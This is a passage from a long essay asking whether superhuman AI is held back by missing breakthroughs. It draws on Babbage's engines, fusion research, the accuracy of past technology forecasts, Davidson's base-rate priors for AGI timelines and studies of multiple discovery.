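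A common explanation for Babbage's failure was that Victorian workshops could not make parts accurately enough. In 1985 the Science Museum in London set out to test this by building Difference Engine No. 2, a more economical design that Babbage drew between 1847 and 1849. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the project was meant to find out whether Babbage could have built the engine and whether it would have worked. His twenty large drawings did not specify materials, manufacturing methods or how accurate each part had to be, so the team worked these out by measuring surviving parts of the first engine. They made the new parts no more precisely than Clement had, and corrected a few mistakes in the drawings.

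The engine worked. Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2* dates completion of the main part to June 1991, while History of Information's *Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 and its Printer are Finally Constructed* says November. The calculating section has about 4,000 parts, and so does the printer, which the museum finished in 2002. Doron Swade, the curator who led the project, concluded in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that history had misjudged Babbage.

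The result is strong evidence that the design was sound and that Victorian precision was good enough for it, but weaker evidence that Babbage could have finished the engine in the 1840s. The museum used modern machine tools to make thousands of parts that Clement's workmen would have had to make one at a time, at great expense. But the Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard read about Babbage's work, had a smaller difference engine running by 1843, and later built and sold a full-sized one. Their success suggests that Babbage's main problem was managing an ambitious project rather than the state of engineering.

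The Analytical Engine was a much harder project, so Difference Engine No. 2 is weaker evidence about whether it could have been built. It would have needed many more parts, and Babbage kept revising the design until his death in 1871, so he left no finished plans. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science admired its ingenuity but advised against building it, because the members could not estimate the cost or be sure it would work. Nobody has since tested the design by building the machine.

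Babbage had the ideas before the money, the order McCarthy recommended, yet nobody had a general-purpose computer until about a century later. Funding was not the only reason for the delay. The electrical relay, a switch that lets one current control another, dates from the 1830s and was far cheaper than a train of gearwheels. In 1886 the philosopher Charles Peirce pointed out that such switches could perform logical operations, but only in a private letter, which may be partly why engineers did not start building relay computers until the 1930s.

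### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron and release 17.6 million electronvolts. The nuclei repel each other, which made Cockcroft and Walton's proton beam so wasteful. Fusion projects therefore heat the fuel until it becomes a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and keep it hot so that nuclei that fail to fuse in one collision keep their energy for the next.

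The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what this requires. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy, E_α = 3.5 million electronvolts, and can leave it in the plasma as heat, while the neutron escapes. For the plasma to stay hot without outside help, this heating must at least match the losses:

¼ n² ⟨σv⟩ E_α ≥ 3nT/τ.

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium. T is the temperature, expressed as an energy, and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. The confinement time, τ, is a measure of insulation: the energy in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly with the square of T, and the condition becomes approximately

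n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹,

with T in thousands of electronvolts and τ in seconds. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air, would meet it at a temperature of 15 (about 170 million degrees) if τ were two seconds. The other main approach is to crush a pellet of fuel with lasers, which makes n enormous but keeps the fuel together for only about a ten-billionth of a second.

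A reactor can produce a net gain without fully meeting this condition. Q is the fusion power divided by the external heating power supplied to the plasma. At a given temperature, a steady plasma needs Q/(Q + 5) of the value required for self-heating, which is one-sixth for Q = 1 and two-thirds for Q = 10.

The sun shows that fusion is possible, but not that a fusion power station is, because nobody can copy the way the sun does it. Its core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and depends on the sun's enormous size to hold the heat in.

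### False starts and missing money

In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then director of Britain's nuclear research laboratory at Harwell, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion by heat. ZETA squeezed deuterium with a powerful electric current, and his team had detected neutrons. Further tests showed that the neutrons moved faster in one direction than in the other, which would not happen in a uniformly hot plasma, where nuclei collide from all directions. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated a small number of nuclei, which produced neutrons much as a particle beam does. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

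Such instabilities were the main scientific problem for decades. A plasma wriggles, leaks and becomes turbulent, so confinement times were much shorter than simple theory predicted. Progress came partly from ideas such as the tokamak, developed by Soviet physicists, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets and a current through the plasma hold it away from the walls. In 1982 a German team found that a strongly heated plasma can suddenly switch to a state in which it holds its heat about twice as well, which no theory had predicted.

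Defenders of fusion often say that governments never paid for it. In 1976 US officials drew up schedules for a demonstration power plant at different levels of funding. The most expensive schedule had a plant running by about 1990, while spending near the 1976 level would never produce one. Actual spending later fell below even that level, so it is unfair to blame scientists for the missed dates of the 1990s. But the officials wrote their schedules before anyone knew how badly heated plasmas would leak, so there is little reason to think that full funding would have produced a working plant on time.

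### From a laser shot to a power station

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California was the first to get more energy out of fusion than it put into the fuel target. In December 2022, according to heise's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) notes that a gain above one had been the goal since 2009. The scientists had planned to reach it by 2012, so they were ten years late. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, has since reported yields of 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 in April 2025, when the lasers delivered 2.08.

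These figures leave out the electricity that powers the lasers, about 300 megajoules a shot. A power station that turned 40 per cent of the record 8.6 megajoules into electricity would get back 3.4 megajoules, about 1 per cent of what it had used. With lasers this inefficient, it would need a gain of about 370 to break even. Lasers that turned 15 per cent of their electricity into light would cut the required gain to about 17. Slides by Brunton (2026) set a target of more than 30 megajoules from a 2.6-megajoule laser, a gain of about 12. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, with a new pellet each time. NIF was built mainly for nuclear weapons research, so its inefficiency is not a fair measure of what engineers could achieve.

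No tokamak has reached Q = 1, the point at which fusion power equals the heating power put in. The Joint European Torus in England came closest in 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Its intended successor, the international ITER project in southern France, aims for Q = 10 from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER was originally due to produce plasma in 2016. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that research is now due to start in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

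Manufacturing problems caused much of the recent delay. Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track* reports that workers lowered the first section of the reactor's core into place in May 2022 and had to take it out 14 months later for repair. Cooling pipes had cracked, and the edges of some sections did not match well enough to weld. Assembly has gone better since. ITER (2026) announced in July that six of nine sections were in place, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that workers installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, with less than five centimetres of clearance on either side.

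Private companies hope to get there first with smaller machines. The best funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts, is building a tokamak called SPARC with magnets made from newer superconductors, which produce stronger fields. Fusion power in a given volume rises roughly with the fourth power of the field if other conditions stay the same, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. The company said in 2021 that it would demonstrate net energy by 2025. In July 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80 per cent complete but gave no finishing date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's blog, that operation would begin "in coming months" and that the design could exceed Q = 10. The company has tested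 the magnets but not its prediction for the plasma.

China's BEST tokamak has a similar timetable. It is due to be completed at the end of 2027 and to demonstrate electricity generation in about 2030, according to *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use*, a report by the state-media outlet Global Times.

Even at Q = 10, a power station would have little electricity to sell. Suppose it puts 50 megawatts of heat into the plasma and gets 500 back. Turbines might turn that into 200 megawatts of electricity, but the heating equipment could use 125 of those, and refrigerators, pumps and other systems would take much of the rest. The plant would also have to make its own tritium, which decays within years and hardly exists in nature. Designers plan to surround the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it, but nobody has run a reactor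 that replaces all the tritium it burns. The walls must also survive years of neutron bombardment.

Fusion companies still raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years of the survey, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the companies expect commercial electricity by the 2030s. Companies that need investors have a reason to give early dates, so their forecasts are weak evidence of when it will happen.

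### Smil's sceptical reading

In *Invention and Innovation* (2023), Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and technology, includes fusion among the inventions that people keep waiting for. He also discusses inventions that people welcomed and later regretted, such as leaded petrol and DDT, and others that never dominated as expected, such as airships and supersonic airliners. He argues that disappointment is a normal result of invention and that people forget this because they generalise from electronics. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a 32-fold increase every ten years. Crop yields and engines improve far more slowly. At 2 per cent a year, doubling takes 35 years.

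This is a good reason to distrust announced dates, and it counters the habit of citing only the aeroplane and the atomic bomb. But Smil chose his examples because they had disappointed people, so they aren't evidence of how often ambitious goals fail. Few of them are things that people proved unable to make. Leaded petrol, for example, worked as its inventors intended but also poisoned people. Smil's contrast with electronics also applies only partly to AI, because AI runs on the chips he treats as the exception, though faster chips do not guarantee better ideas.

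### Where ingenuity ran short

Babbage's case is mostly one of wasted ingenuity. He had worked out the main principles of the computer, but he lacked a finished design, a reliable partnership with his engineer, and a customer who wanted the machine enough to keep paying. Only the long neglect of relays looks like a missing idea, and finding it meant connecting two things that were already known.

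Fusion has faced both gaps in understanding and failures of execution. For decades physicists did not understand plasmas well enough to confine them, and more money would have helped only by letting them find out sooner. Better quality control could have prevented the cracked pipes at ITER. The HIV vaccine is the clearest failure of ingenuity so far, because capable people have had money and a strong motive for four decades and still do not know how to produce the required immunity reliably in humans.

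Both cases support the weaker claim that a hard problem can hold up talented, well-funded researchers for a working lifetime. They offer less support for the idea that such problems need an Einstein. Fusion and vaccine researchers have mostly lacked detailed knowledge of how a plasma or an immune system behaves, which large teams have gained through long series of experiments. If AI is stuck for the same reason, its progress will depend heavily on how quickly researchers can run experiments. Many AI experiments take hours or days, while a vaccine trial takes years.

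## How often are ambitious goals reached?

Flight and fusion are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often people reach goals like these. A fair count requires checking every item on a list written before the outcomes were clear. Three such lists, from the 1660s, 1964 and 1967, together contain about 150 hopes and forecasts.

### Boyle's wishes

In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle, a founder of the Royal Society, listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve, without giving dates or odds. He wanted people to be able to fly, work for long periods under water and find their longitude at sea. He also hoped for lighter armour, faster-growing crops, drugs to relieve pain and alter the mind, the transmutation of metals and longer lives.

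The share of Boyle's wishes that have come true depends on how generously one reads them. On a strict reading, about nine (38 per cent) clearly have: flight, underwater work, longitude, armour, crops, drugs, parabolic lenses, varnish that smells when rubbed, and some outward marks of youth, such as new teeth and coloured hair. A lenient reader can reach about 20 (83 per cent) by counting, for example, a few atoms of gold made in an accelerator as the transmutation of metals, and organ transplants as the cure of diseases "by Transplantation". Boyle probably meant moving a disease out of the patient and into an animal or plant, which nobody can do. Some wishes have not come true on any reading, such as teaching people to live like fish by practice alone.

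Selection bias affects even Boyle's list. Few people outside the history of science had heard of it until 2010, when the Royal Society exhibited it for its 350th anniversary and newspapers marvelled at how much had come true. The list would have been less interesting to exhibit if none of the wishes had come true. Those that did also took up to three and a half centuries, so they are poor evidence about what people can do in a few decades.

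### The RAND panel of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected forecasts for the next fifty years from 82 experts. About half of them worked or consulted for RAND, the American research institute that published the study. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first named inventions its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers to 49 items and asked the members how likely each item was to arrive in various periods. For each item, they worked out the year by which each member gave it an even chance of arriving, then took the median of those years. In later rounds they told the panel what the majority thought and asked dissenters for their reasons. This procedure, the Delphi method, is meant to pool expert judgement without a meeting that one persuasive speaker could dominate.

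The resulting dates were not very stable. For widespread use of drugs that change personality, the median date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question during that time and could not say why the date had moved. Ten years later, in another RAND report, *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

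Nobody seems to have scored the whole survey. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a look back for RAND, picks out some correct predictions, such as artificial organs and automatic translation, and some wrong ones, such as the control of gravity, but gives no overall share. The survey's final list has 31 breakthroughs. By a rough count in 2026, nine have clearly been achieved, including desalination, oral contraceptives, translation and the repair of some inherited defects by altering genes. Five more are arguable. For example, physicists have built X-ray lasers, but that item also mentions gamma rays. The other 17 have not happened, so the share achieved is between 29 and 45 per cent.

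The list is in order of median date, and that order helped predict which items would happen. All of the first seven have happened, but none of the last eight have, including telepathy and breeding intelligent apes for menial work. The panel gave the first 19 items at least an even chance of happening by 2000. By 2026, nine of those had clearly happened, four arguably had, and six, including fusion power, had not. Forecasts at even odds should come true about half the time, as these did, although some of the successes came later than the panel expected.

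### A hundred innovations and eight judges

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists judge the list and found that fewer than half had come true in time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the figure at about 45 per cent and explains the scoring. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

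That threshold is fairly strict. If six judges give a forecast a 2 and two give it a 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails, even though three-quarters of the judges think the innovation has arrived. Vague wording caused more trouble. The judges agreed about television broadcasts from satellites to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Accuracy varied widely between fields and was notably high for computers and communications. This fits Smil's view that electronics is a misleading guide to the rest of technology.

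Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser has a good argument that they expected that many of the innovations to arrive, though this is not obvious. They described a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances of between 17 and 83 per cent. They must therefore have given the hundred likelier innovations chances above 83 per cent. If so, they were hugely overconfident, while the RAND panel, which stated its odds explicitly, did much better.

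Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. This is better evidence about expert doubt than the story of Newcomb, because Wise did not choose doubters because they were wrong. It gives no reason to trust sceptics more or less than enthusiasts.

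These shares are hard to apply to superhuman machine intelligence. Kahn and Wiener's list mixes routine extensions of existing technology with wild hopes, so 45 per cent is an average over goals of very different difficulty. The RAND list also includes only items that some expert had thought feasible, which probably raises the success rate.

### Conjectures and research fields

Mathematical conjectures are useful here because everyone can agree on when one has been resolved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a study in which the research group AI Impacts collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and resolved. The group used a method that counts each open conjecture for as long as its record runs, because averaging the times for resolved conjectures would have left out the open ones. For example, if 5 of 50 conjectures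 are resolved in their first decade, 90 per cent remain open. If 30 of those still open are old enough to have a second decade on record, and 3 of the 30 are resolved in it, then 90 per cent remain open through that decade too, and the estimated share still open after both decades is 81 per cent.

The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. On this curve, mathematicians settle a quarter of conjectures within 50 years and 45 per cent within a century. An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year, however long it has been open. However, there are few data points for very old conjectures, and the list has biases that could skew the estimate either way. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it, which would make the half-life look too short, or because it was unusually hard, which would make it look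 too long. The data also stop in 2020, before AI systems began to settle open conjectures.

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment found a much higher success rate, but for an easier goal. They examined ten academic fields that each aim to develop a particular technology, and asked when each became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and researchers without relying on a small group of backers. Eight had done so, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18. One of the eight is fusion, so a field can count as a success here without having produced its technology.

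The two exceptions were a field that aims to build objects atom by atom and a programme to reverse ageing. Both lacked prototypes and had met resistance from mainstream scientists. The scientists may have judged them correctly, or their resistance may have kept money away, as Lighthill's report did for British AI, but two cases are too few to tell which. Snodin adds that he and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had faded away, so eight out of ten is probably too high even as a rate of survival.

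### A forecast built from failures

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) used historical frequencies to estimate when AGI will arrive. His definition of AGI adds the condition that the software costs no more than a human for the same work. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He asked what chance of success that person should expect.

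Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the chance is the same every day but unknown, and that before the first observation every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure before she began to count. For AGI, the unbroken run consists of failures. After 64 years without it, the chance of another such year is 65/66, and the chance of 16 more is

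65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80.

This gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson considered that too high, because the same rule gives it a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of trial length. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the chance of success within the first ten years from 91 to 99 per cent.

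His own version has four inputs. A trial is a unit of effort, such as a year of research, and a start date determines how many failed trials to count. The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting estimate when failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

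1/(N + n/v).

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example of how failures lower the estimated chance of success. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and there is one virtual success, a hundred failures halve the chance of success on the next trial to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, they reduce it only to 1/110. Davidson mostly used one virtual success. In that case, if the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance that somebody has succeeded reaches 50 per cent after N − 1 trials.

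### Four reference classes

The result depends mainly on the first-trial probability, and Davidson looked for plausible values in four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76. But he knew his list favoured successes, so he suggested 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one.

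The technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 provide a check on such figures. If ten fields were each trying to build something transformative, a high yearly chance for each would imply a flood of revolutions. Davidson expected fewer than half a success among them in ten years, and set an upper limit of 1/100. (Half a success in a hundred field-years is 1 in 200 a year, but he put very little stock in the exact numbers.)

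He also considered how rarely any technology has transformed work and society. He counted two such events and, after allowing for faster recent technological progress, arrived at an upper limit of 1/130. He got 1/170 from mathematical conjectures, which had the best data of the four, but he considered them the least informative because proving a theorem is so unlike building AGI.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. After 64 failures, the chance that the next year also fails is then 363/364, and for all 16 years to 2036 it is

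363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or 4.2 per cent. (Epoch AI's guide mistakenly gives 4 per cent as the first-trial probability.)

Counting calendar years doesn't account for how many people are working on the problem, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He assumed that a typical field's total grows by 4.3 per cent a year and that AI's grows by 11 per cent, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary ones. That makes about 159 failed trials by 2020 and another 40 trials by 2036, and the chance of success becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent. When he based trials on the computing power used to train the largest systems, which has grown much faster, his central estimate was 15 per cent. Averaging over several such models,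 he gave AGI an 8 per cent chance by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

### What 64 failures say about impossibility

Critics sometimes treat AI's long failure to produce AGI as a sign that nobody can build it. How strong a sign it is depends on how soon one expected success. Suppose that someone in 1956 gave a 10 per cent chance to AGI being impossible, and otherwise accepted a first-trial probability of 1/300. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures were certain. If it is possible, their probability was 299/363, or 82 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AGI is impossible becomes

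0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 299/363) ≈ 0.12.

So 64 years of failure should raise her estimate only from 10 to about 12 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The last row uses Laplace's original rule.

| First-trial probability | Median wait if AGI is possible | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Chance of AGI by 2036 if it is possible | Chance that AGI is impossible, after 64 failures |
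|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 94% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 82% | 4.2% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 61% | 8.9% | 15% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 43% | 12% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 1 year | 1.5% | 20% | 88% |

This simplifies Davidson's treatment. He mixed models based on years, researchers and computing power, gave "impossible" a starting weight of 10 per cent in his central case, and adjusted all the weights together. The models based on researchers and computing power predicted earlier success, so the failures raise the probability of impossibility somewhat more in his full mixture than they do here.

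The failure to build AGI so far should change the forecasts of people who expected it within a few years much more than those of people who expected a long wait. Someone who began with McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years has little reason to change that estimate after 64 years without AGI. In Davidson's framework, a very low chance of AGI in the next few decades has to come mostly from pessimism that was already justified in 1956. Critics who argue that AGI is too hard to build therefore need a reason other than the lack of success so far.

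### Testing the method

Davidson's list of 11 successes contains no failures, and including even a few would lengthen the median wait. If, for each of the 11, another field never succeeded and was forgotten, the median wait for all 22 would be at least as long as the slowest success took. By choosing 1/300, Davidson allowed for a median of about 300 years instead of 75. This large correction is a guess, because nobody has counted the forgotten fields.

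The choice of classes is also a matter of judgement. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Anyone who puts AGI in that class will start far below 1/300. Davidson thought reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Lowering or raising them by a factor of three changes the 4.2 per cent to 1.6 or 8.9 per cent.

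In some versions of the difficulty objection, AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, while the basic model treats it as a single event. Davidson tried a version in which researchers must reach several independent goals, keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent with one goal to 5.4 with two and 6.9 with a hundred. When there are many goals to reach, early success is very unlikely, so early failure is weaker evidence against later success, and more of the hundred-year chance falls in the later decades. But a critic who believes that AGI needs a hundred independent discoveries is unlikely to accept the same hundred-year chance. Davidson also made no assumption about how many goals researchers have already reached.

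The method's most serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that it ignores all direct evidence of progress. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, and the same rule will give a chance of 1 − 369/379, or 2.6 per cent, for the ten years to 2036. The chance falls from 4.2 per cent because six more years will have passed without success, however much AI systems improved in those years.

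The English engineer George Cayley sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings in 1799. Someone who applied the rule at the end of 1899, starting from 1/300 and counting a hundred years of failure since Cayley's sketch, would have given powered flight a chance of 4/403, or 1 per cent, by the end of 1903. That estimate would have been reasonable for someone who knew nothing else, but it ignored Lilienthal's gliders and Langley's model. The rule would also have given perpetual motion a small chance every year, since it treats a goal that physics forbids the same way as one that is nearly within reach. Davidson called his result a prior, a starting point for people who then consider other evidence, and it is best used that way.

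### Ideas nobody has had yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, even with better data. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age story. Someone predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, the forecaster invents it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, since the prediction would have to contain the concept.

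Lists of goals are a poor guide to how much science will achieve in total, because they leave out unexpected inventions like radar. Professional forecasters concede much of this. Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs, and Time's *The Futurists* reported the same admission from others, with nuclear fission as the example. The blog post *Welcome to the Future* argues that Galileo could have imagined a helicopter but would have been baffled by a radar installation.

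But people can often describe a goal long before anyone has the concepts needed to reach it. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994 with mathematics that nobody in Fermat's time could have described. A forecaster in 1637 who had good data on earlier conjectures could still have estimated how long a proof might take, much as an insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. AGI is this kind of goal because it is defined by what the machine must do, not how it works.

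Popper and MacIntyre's argument therefore still allows forecasts from base rates, but it limits how far anyone can improve on them. If AGI depends on concepts that nobody has yet, no one can list them and work out how long each will take. The same limit applies to critics who say the missing idea will need another Einstein, since they too are making a prediction about an idea nobody has had. They can still argue from the past, by showing that breakthroughs of this size have usually come from a very few exceptional people.

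## Do breakthroughs depend on exceptional people?

Charles Darwin had worked on natural selection for twenty years when, in 1858, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay that set out the same theory. If Darwin had died young, biologists would still have had the theory. Many other discoveries were made independently by two or more people, and sociologists call them multiples. If great ideas are usually multiples, the lack of one particular person is unlikely to delay AI by a century, because somebody else would probably have the missing idea before long.

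### The case for inevitability

In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions that two or more people made independently. People usually take such lists to show that a discovery becomes almost certain once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observes that this theory is itself a multiple, since people had been proposing it independently for centuries.

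Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, made the boldest version of the claim in 1961, when he argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post that quotes this line, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later rediscovered them.

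Merton still thought genius mattered. He went through about 400 papers by the physicist Lord Kelvin and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin shared with a total of 30 other people. Merton thought a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would make the same discoveries without him, but more slowly. If he was right, the lack of an Einstein would delay a field but not stop it.

Merton also pointed out a gap in the evidence that matters for AI. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. A discovery described as "inevitable" might require any ten competent people to work on it, or ten thousand.

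The lists have other weaknesses. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about when two discoveries count as the same. Independence is also hard to establish. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted telephone designs to the patent office on the same day in 1876, but historians still argue over whether Bell took part of his design from Gray.

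### How often two people have the same idea

A list of discoveries that more than one person made independently shows that this happens, but measuring how often requires a sample that also includes discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure this.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Of those, 63 per cent said it had happened at some point, and 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. The two figures are consistent, since someone who completes 40 projects at that risk has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

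Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins. Biologists normally submit a finished structure to a shared databank before they publish it, and the databank keeps it confidential until publication, so the records include teams that finished second. They show that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017.

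The rate for patents appears far lower. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, a rate of 0.02 per cent.

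Yet Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found that multiple invention was extremely common among famous inventions. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for rivals to each inventor. For 105 of them (55 per cent), someone else had independently described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38 per cent), someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions and showed no clear trend over time.

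### Why the rates differ

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. Potter's 55 per cent includes a transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built one that worked. It also includes failed attempts, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia under high pressure. An interference, by contrast, arises only when two people apply to patent the same thing within a few years of each other.

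Importance explains more of the difference. Many more people look for a cure for a common disease than study the shape of an obscure protein. Hill and Stein used facts available before the work began, such as whether a protein occurs in humans, to predict how often other scientists would cite a paper on it. The proteins with the highest predicted citations attracted far more teams. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. The inventions Potter studied are all famous, so the high rate he found is compatible with a rate of 2 or 3 per cent for ordinary papers.

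Publication also hides multiples, because it stops rivals before they finish. Suppose two teams are working on the same problem, and each would solve it at some random point in the next ten years. Whoever is second gives up on reading the winner's paper, which appears six months after the winner finishes. A historian will record a multiple only if the two finish within six months of each other. The chance of that is

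1 − (9.5/10)² ≈ 0.10.

Both teams would have succeeded every time, but the record lists only one discoverer in nine cases out of ten. So the measured rate of simultaneous discovery can be far lower than the share of discoveries that someone else would have made if the first discoverer had not.

Other errors inflate the count. Historians search harder for forgotten rivals of a famous inventor, and some rivals were not really independent. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers from competing companies who met every two months or so to develop mobile-phone standards. Meeting in person made two inventors up to about five times as likely to produce similar inventions. If one brilliant engineer at such a meeting gives everyone else a hint, several companies may file similar patents that all depend on her.

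Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support a claim that strong. For most of the inventions he counted, no rival came close to succeeding, although some rivals may have stopped when they heard that someone else had succeeded.

### Would someone else have done it later?

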